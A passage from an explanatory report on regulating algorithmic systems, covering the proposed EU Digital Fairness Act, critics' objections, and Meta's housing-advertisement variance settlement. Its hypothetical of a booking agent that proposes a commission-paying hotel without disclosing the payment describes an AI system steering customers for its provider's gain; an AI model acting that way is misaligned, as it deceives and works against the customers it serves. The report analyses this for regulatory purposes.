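An inspector could check for each of these by opening the app and looking for a switch. But according to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act In Focus* (2026), the duty covers only products that are "designed to, or can reasonably be foreseen to" encourage compulsive or excessive use. Companies will therefore argue first about whether their product's design or foreseeable effects bring it under the duty. A video service with internal forecasts of longer viewing would struggle to argue that they don't, while the maker of a Spanish-learning app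 might say that the app encourages frequent but not excessive use.

The rule for shopping agents leaves an authority with even less to prove. Suppose an agent that books hotels proposes a $210 room from a hotel that pays the agent's provider $12 for the proposal, rather than a similar $200 room from a hotel that pays nothing. Under the general test, an authority would try to show that the payment influenced the choice, perhaps by changing the payments and repeating the search. The provider could respond that the more expensive room had better reviews. Under Article 26(4)(b), the authority would need only the record of the payment and a log showing that the agent booked the room without disclosing the payment and asking the customer to confirm.

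William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) says the duty would apply even if the customer had told the agent to buy without asking. An agent funded by subscriptions could book on its own, while one funded by commissions would have to stop each time it proposed a contract involving a conflict of interest.

However, a payment is only a rough indicator of what an agent optimises for. The duty would apply even if the $12 room were the best and cheapest available. If every hotel paid the same commission, customers would have to confirm every booking without learning which hotels the agent favoured. An agent might also have learned to prefer hotels with simple booking forms, which would distort its advice without any payment and perhaps without a conflict of interest.

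The wording leaves some common arrangements unclear. CIOtrends' *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* cites the law firm Bristows, which asks whether a commission due only after a completed sale is a payment "for proposing" a contract. If it isn't, companies could avoid that part of the rule by changing when they pay, although the commission might still count as a conflict of interest. William Fry also notes that a shop has an obvious interest in its own products, so its assistant might never be able to buy from its catalogue without asking.

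For cases that still depend on how a system works, Article 34 would let courts and authorities order companies to disclose evidence about how an online practice is designed and operates, with protection for trade secrets. The Commission could investigate the largest cross-border cases itself. Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) describes these as infringements that harm consumers in at least two-thirds of member states, covering two-thirds of the EU's population.

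### Objections to the proposal

Many critics say the Act would do too little for adults, who would have to find the switch and turn off addictive features themselves. In The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, the Belgian MEP Kathleen Van Brempt argues that this puts all the responsibility on users even though the apps' design undermines their choices. The Dutch MEP Kim van Sparrentak fears a new kind of cookie banner, according to *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, a German report on the proposal. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen replied that many adults like some of these features, such as streaks that count consecutive days of exercise or language practice.

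Virkkunen is right that the same feature can help one person and trap another, but that doesn't settle whether it should be on by default. If such features were off at first, as the critics propose, people who wanted streaks could switch them on. This would also produce better evidence, because the share of users who turned on infinite scroll would give some indication of whether users wanted it.

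Others object to gaps in the Act. *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, a German commentary, criticises it because shops could still charge most adults more if they seem wealthy. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that companies would not have to collect extra data to identify minors or vulnerable people, which makes the bans on personalised prices and advertising narrower than they sound. An authority would have to prove what the company knew, so enforcement would again depend on a mental element, even though the Act does not require proof of distortion.

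Companies object that the Act goes too far. PocketGamer.biz's *Have your say* reports that two games industry associations called it "unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate". DIGITALEUROPE's *DFA Industry Joint Letter March 2026* (2026), sent before the proposal, cited the Commission's own Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which had found the evidence for new rules not robust enough. The Board gave that opinion in October 2024 on an earlier review of consumer law, not on the final text.

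If a law bans design features without requiring authorities to prove a harmful effect in each case, legislators need good evidence that those features usually have that effect. Otherwise the law will penalise some harmless designs, and a company could not defend itself by proving that its own design was harmless.

An opinion piece in The Brussels Times, *Europe protects children online. Who protects everyone else?*, proposes extending beyond children another idea from the KIDS Act, under which high-risk services would have to demonstrate that they are safe for children. Such services would be presumed unsafe until shown to be safe, as in Cen and Alur's second kind of audit, which would give companies a reason to produce data. Someone would also have to decide how safe a service must be.

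The Act is still a proposal, and Parliament and the member states have not yet agreed on a text. Feedback is open until at least 14 January 2027. The rules would apply 12 months after entering into force.

### Measuring an effect from logs: Meta's housing advertisements

In one American civil rights case, a company had to meet a numerical target for its system's effects. In June 2022, the US Department of Justice sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act and settled the case at the same time. Someone advertising a flat on Facebook chooses a target audience, and Meta's system decides which of those people see the advertisement. The Department alleged that Meta's system discriminated by characteristics such as race and sex, both intentionally and in its effects. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Act, and agreed to change how it delivered housing advertisements.

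The parties agreed on a measure called variance, which compares the mix of people eligible to see an advertisement with the mix of people to whom Meta showed it. For example, if the audience is divided into men and women, and women make up 50% of the eligible audience but receive 37% of the impressions (showings of the advertisement), the variance is 13 percentage points.

In January 2023, the Department announced the thresholds that Meta had to meet by the end of that year for the vast majority of its housing advertisements:

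| Characteristic | Maximum variance | Share of advertisements that must meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 10% | 91.7% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity | 10% | 81.0% |

Meta could therefore let 83 out of every 1,000 advertisements exceed the limit for sex and 190 exceed the limit for race. Requiring every advertisement to comply would have been unreasonable. If Meta showed an advertisement 100 times to people picked at random from an audience that was half women, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 10 points about 3.5% of the time.

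Meta built a "Variance Reduction System" to meet the thresholds. Once enough people have seen an advertisement, the system compares them with the eligible audience and adjusts who is likely to see it next. An outside reviewer, the consultancy Guidehouse, had to verify whether Meta met the thresholds, and Meta had to give the reviewer the information needed for this. The calculation requires a record of everyone who was eligible as well as everyone who saw the advertisement, so nobody outside the company could have done it from screenshots.

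Neither Meta nor Guidehouse needed to establish what the delivery system was optimising for. But the measurement depended on people's race, which Meta estimated from information such as surnames and postcodes. Errors in such estimates can hide a gap. If a method assigned 20% of each of two groups to the other group at random, a true gap of 15 points would appear as 9 and pass.

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the new system by buying advertisements. It reduced variance but raised the cost of reaching each person. They also criticised the measure itself, for two reasons.

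First, the variance measure counts impressions rather than people. Suppose Meta shows an advertisement 5,700 times to men and 4,300 times to women, from an audience that is half women. The variance is 7 points, which is within the limit. But if 2,850 men each saw it twice and 430 women each saw it ten times, women were only 13% of the people reached.

Second, a company can reduce the gap by showing the advertisement to fewer people. If men received 6,300 impressions and women 3,700, cutting the men's total to 4,500 would reduce the variance from 13 points to about 5 without showing the advertisement to any more women. The company would meet its target even if the regulator had wanted more women to hear about the flat.

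Meta announced plans to extend the system to advertisements for jobs and credit. The settlement provided for court supervision until June 2026. In April 2025, however, an executive order told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws against unintended discriminatory effects, so even effects that are easy to measure may go unpunished.

### Are effects easier to prove than objectives?

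A system's effects are easier to prove than its formula in one respect, because an authority can observe them without first deciding which of several possible formulas the system uses. But an effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise, so the authority needs evidence of both.

Suppose a video service's users watch for 70 minutes a day with autoplay on, while those who have switched it off watch for 40. The 30-minute gap may overstate autoplay's effect, because people who switch it off may watch less anyway. The service then turns autoplay off for a random half of its users, and they watch for 62 minutes, so autoplay adds 8 minutes. The authority could establish this without knowing what the service was trying to maximise.

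Those 8 minutes do not by themselves show a distortion, because some people will be glad they saw the next video, even if others wish they had gone to bed. The UCPD test also requires an impaired decision, so the authority would need evidence of what people wanted, such as the survey answers that Milli and colleagues collected on Twitter. This problem did not arise in the Meta settlement because the parties had agreed on the eligible audience as the baseline, but there is no equally obvious baseline for how long somebody should watch videos.

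Proving that a system caused a harm can also require internal evidence about the system. The authority might find that teenagers who use a service more sleep less, but the company could blame homework or a rival app. A randomised trial would show whether the service is responsible, but usually only the company can run one. Its past trials might already contain the answer, so the authority has good reason to request them even when motives are irrelevant under the rule.

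The system's objective matters more after a finding of liability. When setting the penalty, the Trivago judge considered the extra fees the company had earned and its deliberate design of the algorithm. Under the AI Act, authorities deciding on a fine must consider whether the breach was intentional or negligent. An email showing that managers chose a misleading design because it raised revenue might therefore increase the fine a great deal, even if it added little to the proof of a breach.

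A remedy may also fail if nobody knows what the system optimises for. If TikTok stopped using viewing time as a signal but kept a prediction of whether someone would watch a video to the end, the feed might barely change. If the company kept launching whichever versions raised viewing time in trials, its engineers could bring the effect back without restoring the banned signal. The regular tests of the algorithm that the Commission requested could detect this if they measured what users experienced, not just whether the signal was gone.

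Knowing the objective also helps an authority decide what to check next. Measurements of autoplay reveal little about a feature that does not exist yet, but an inspector who knows that a company keeps whatever raises viewing time has a reason to test its next feature early. She would still have to measure the feature's effects, because predictions based on a known objective can be wrong, as Milli and colleagues found.
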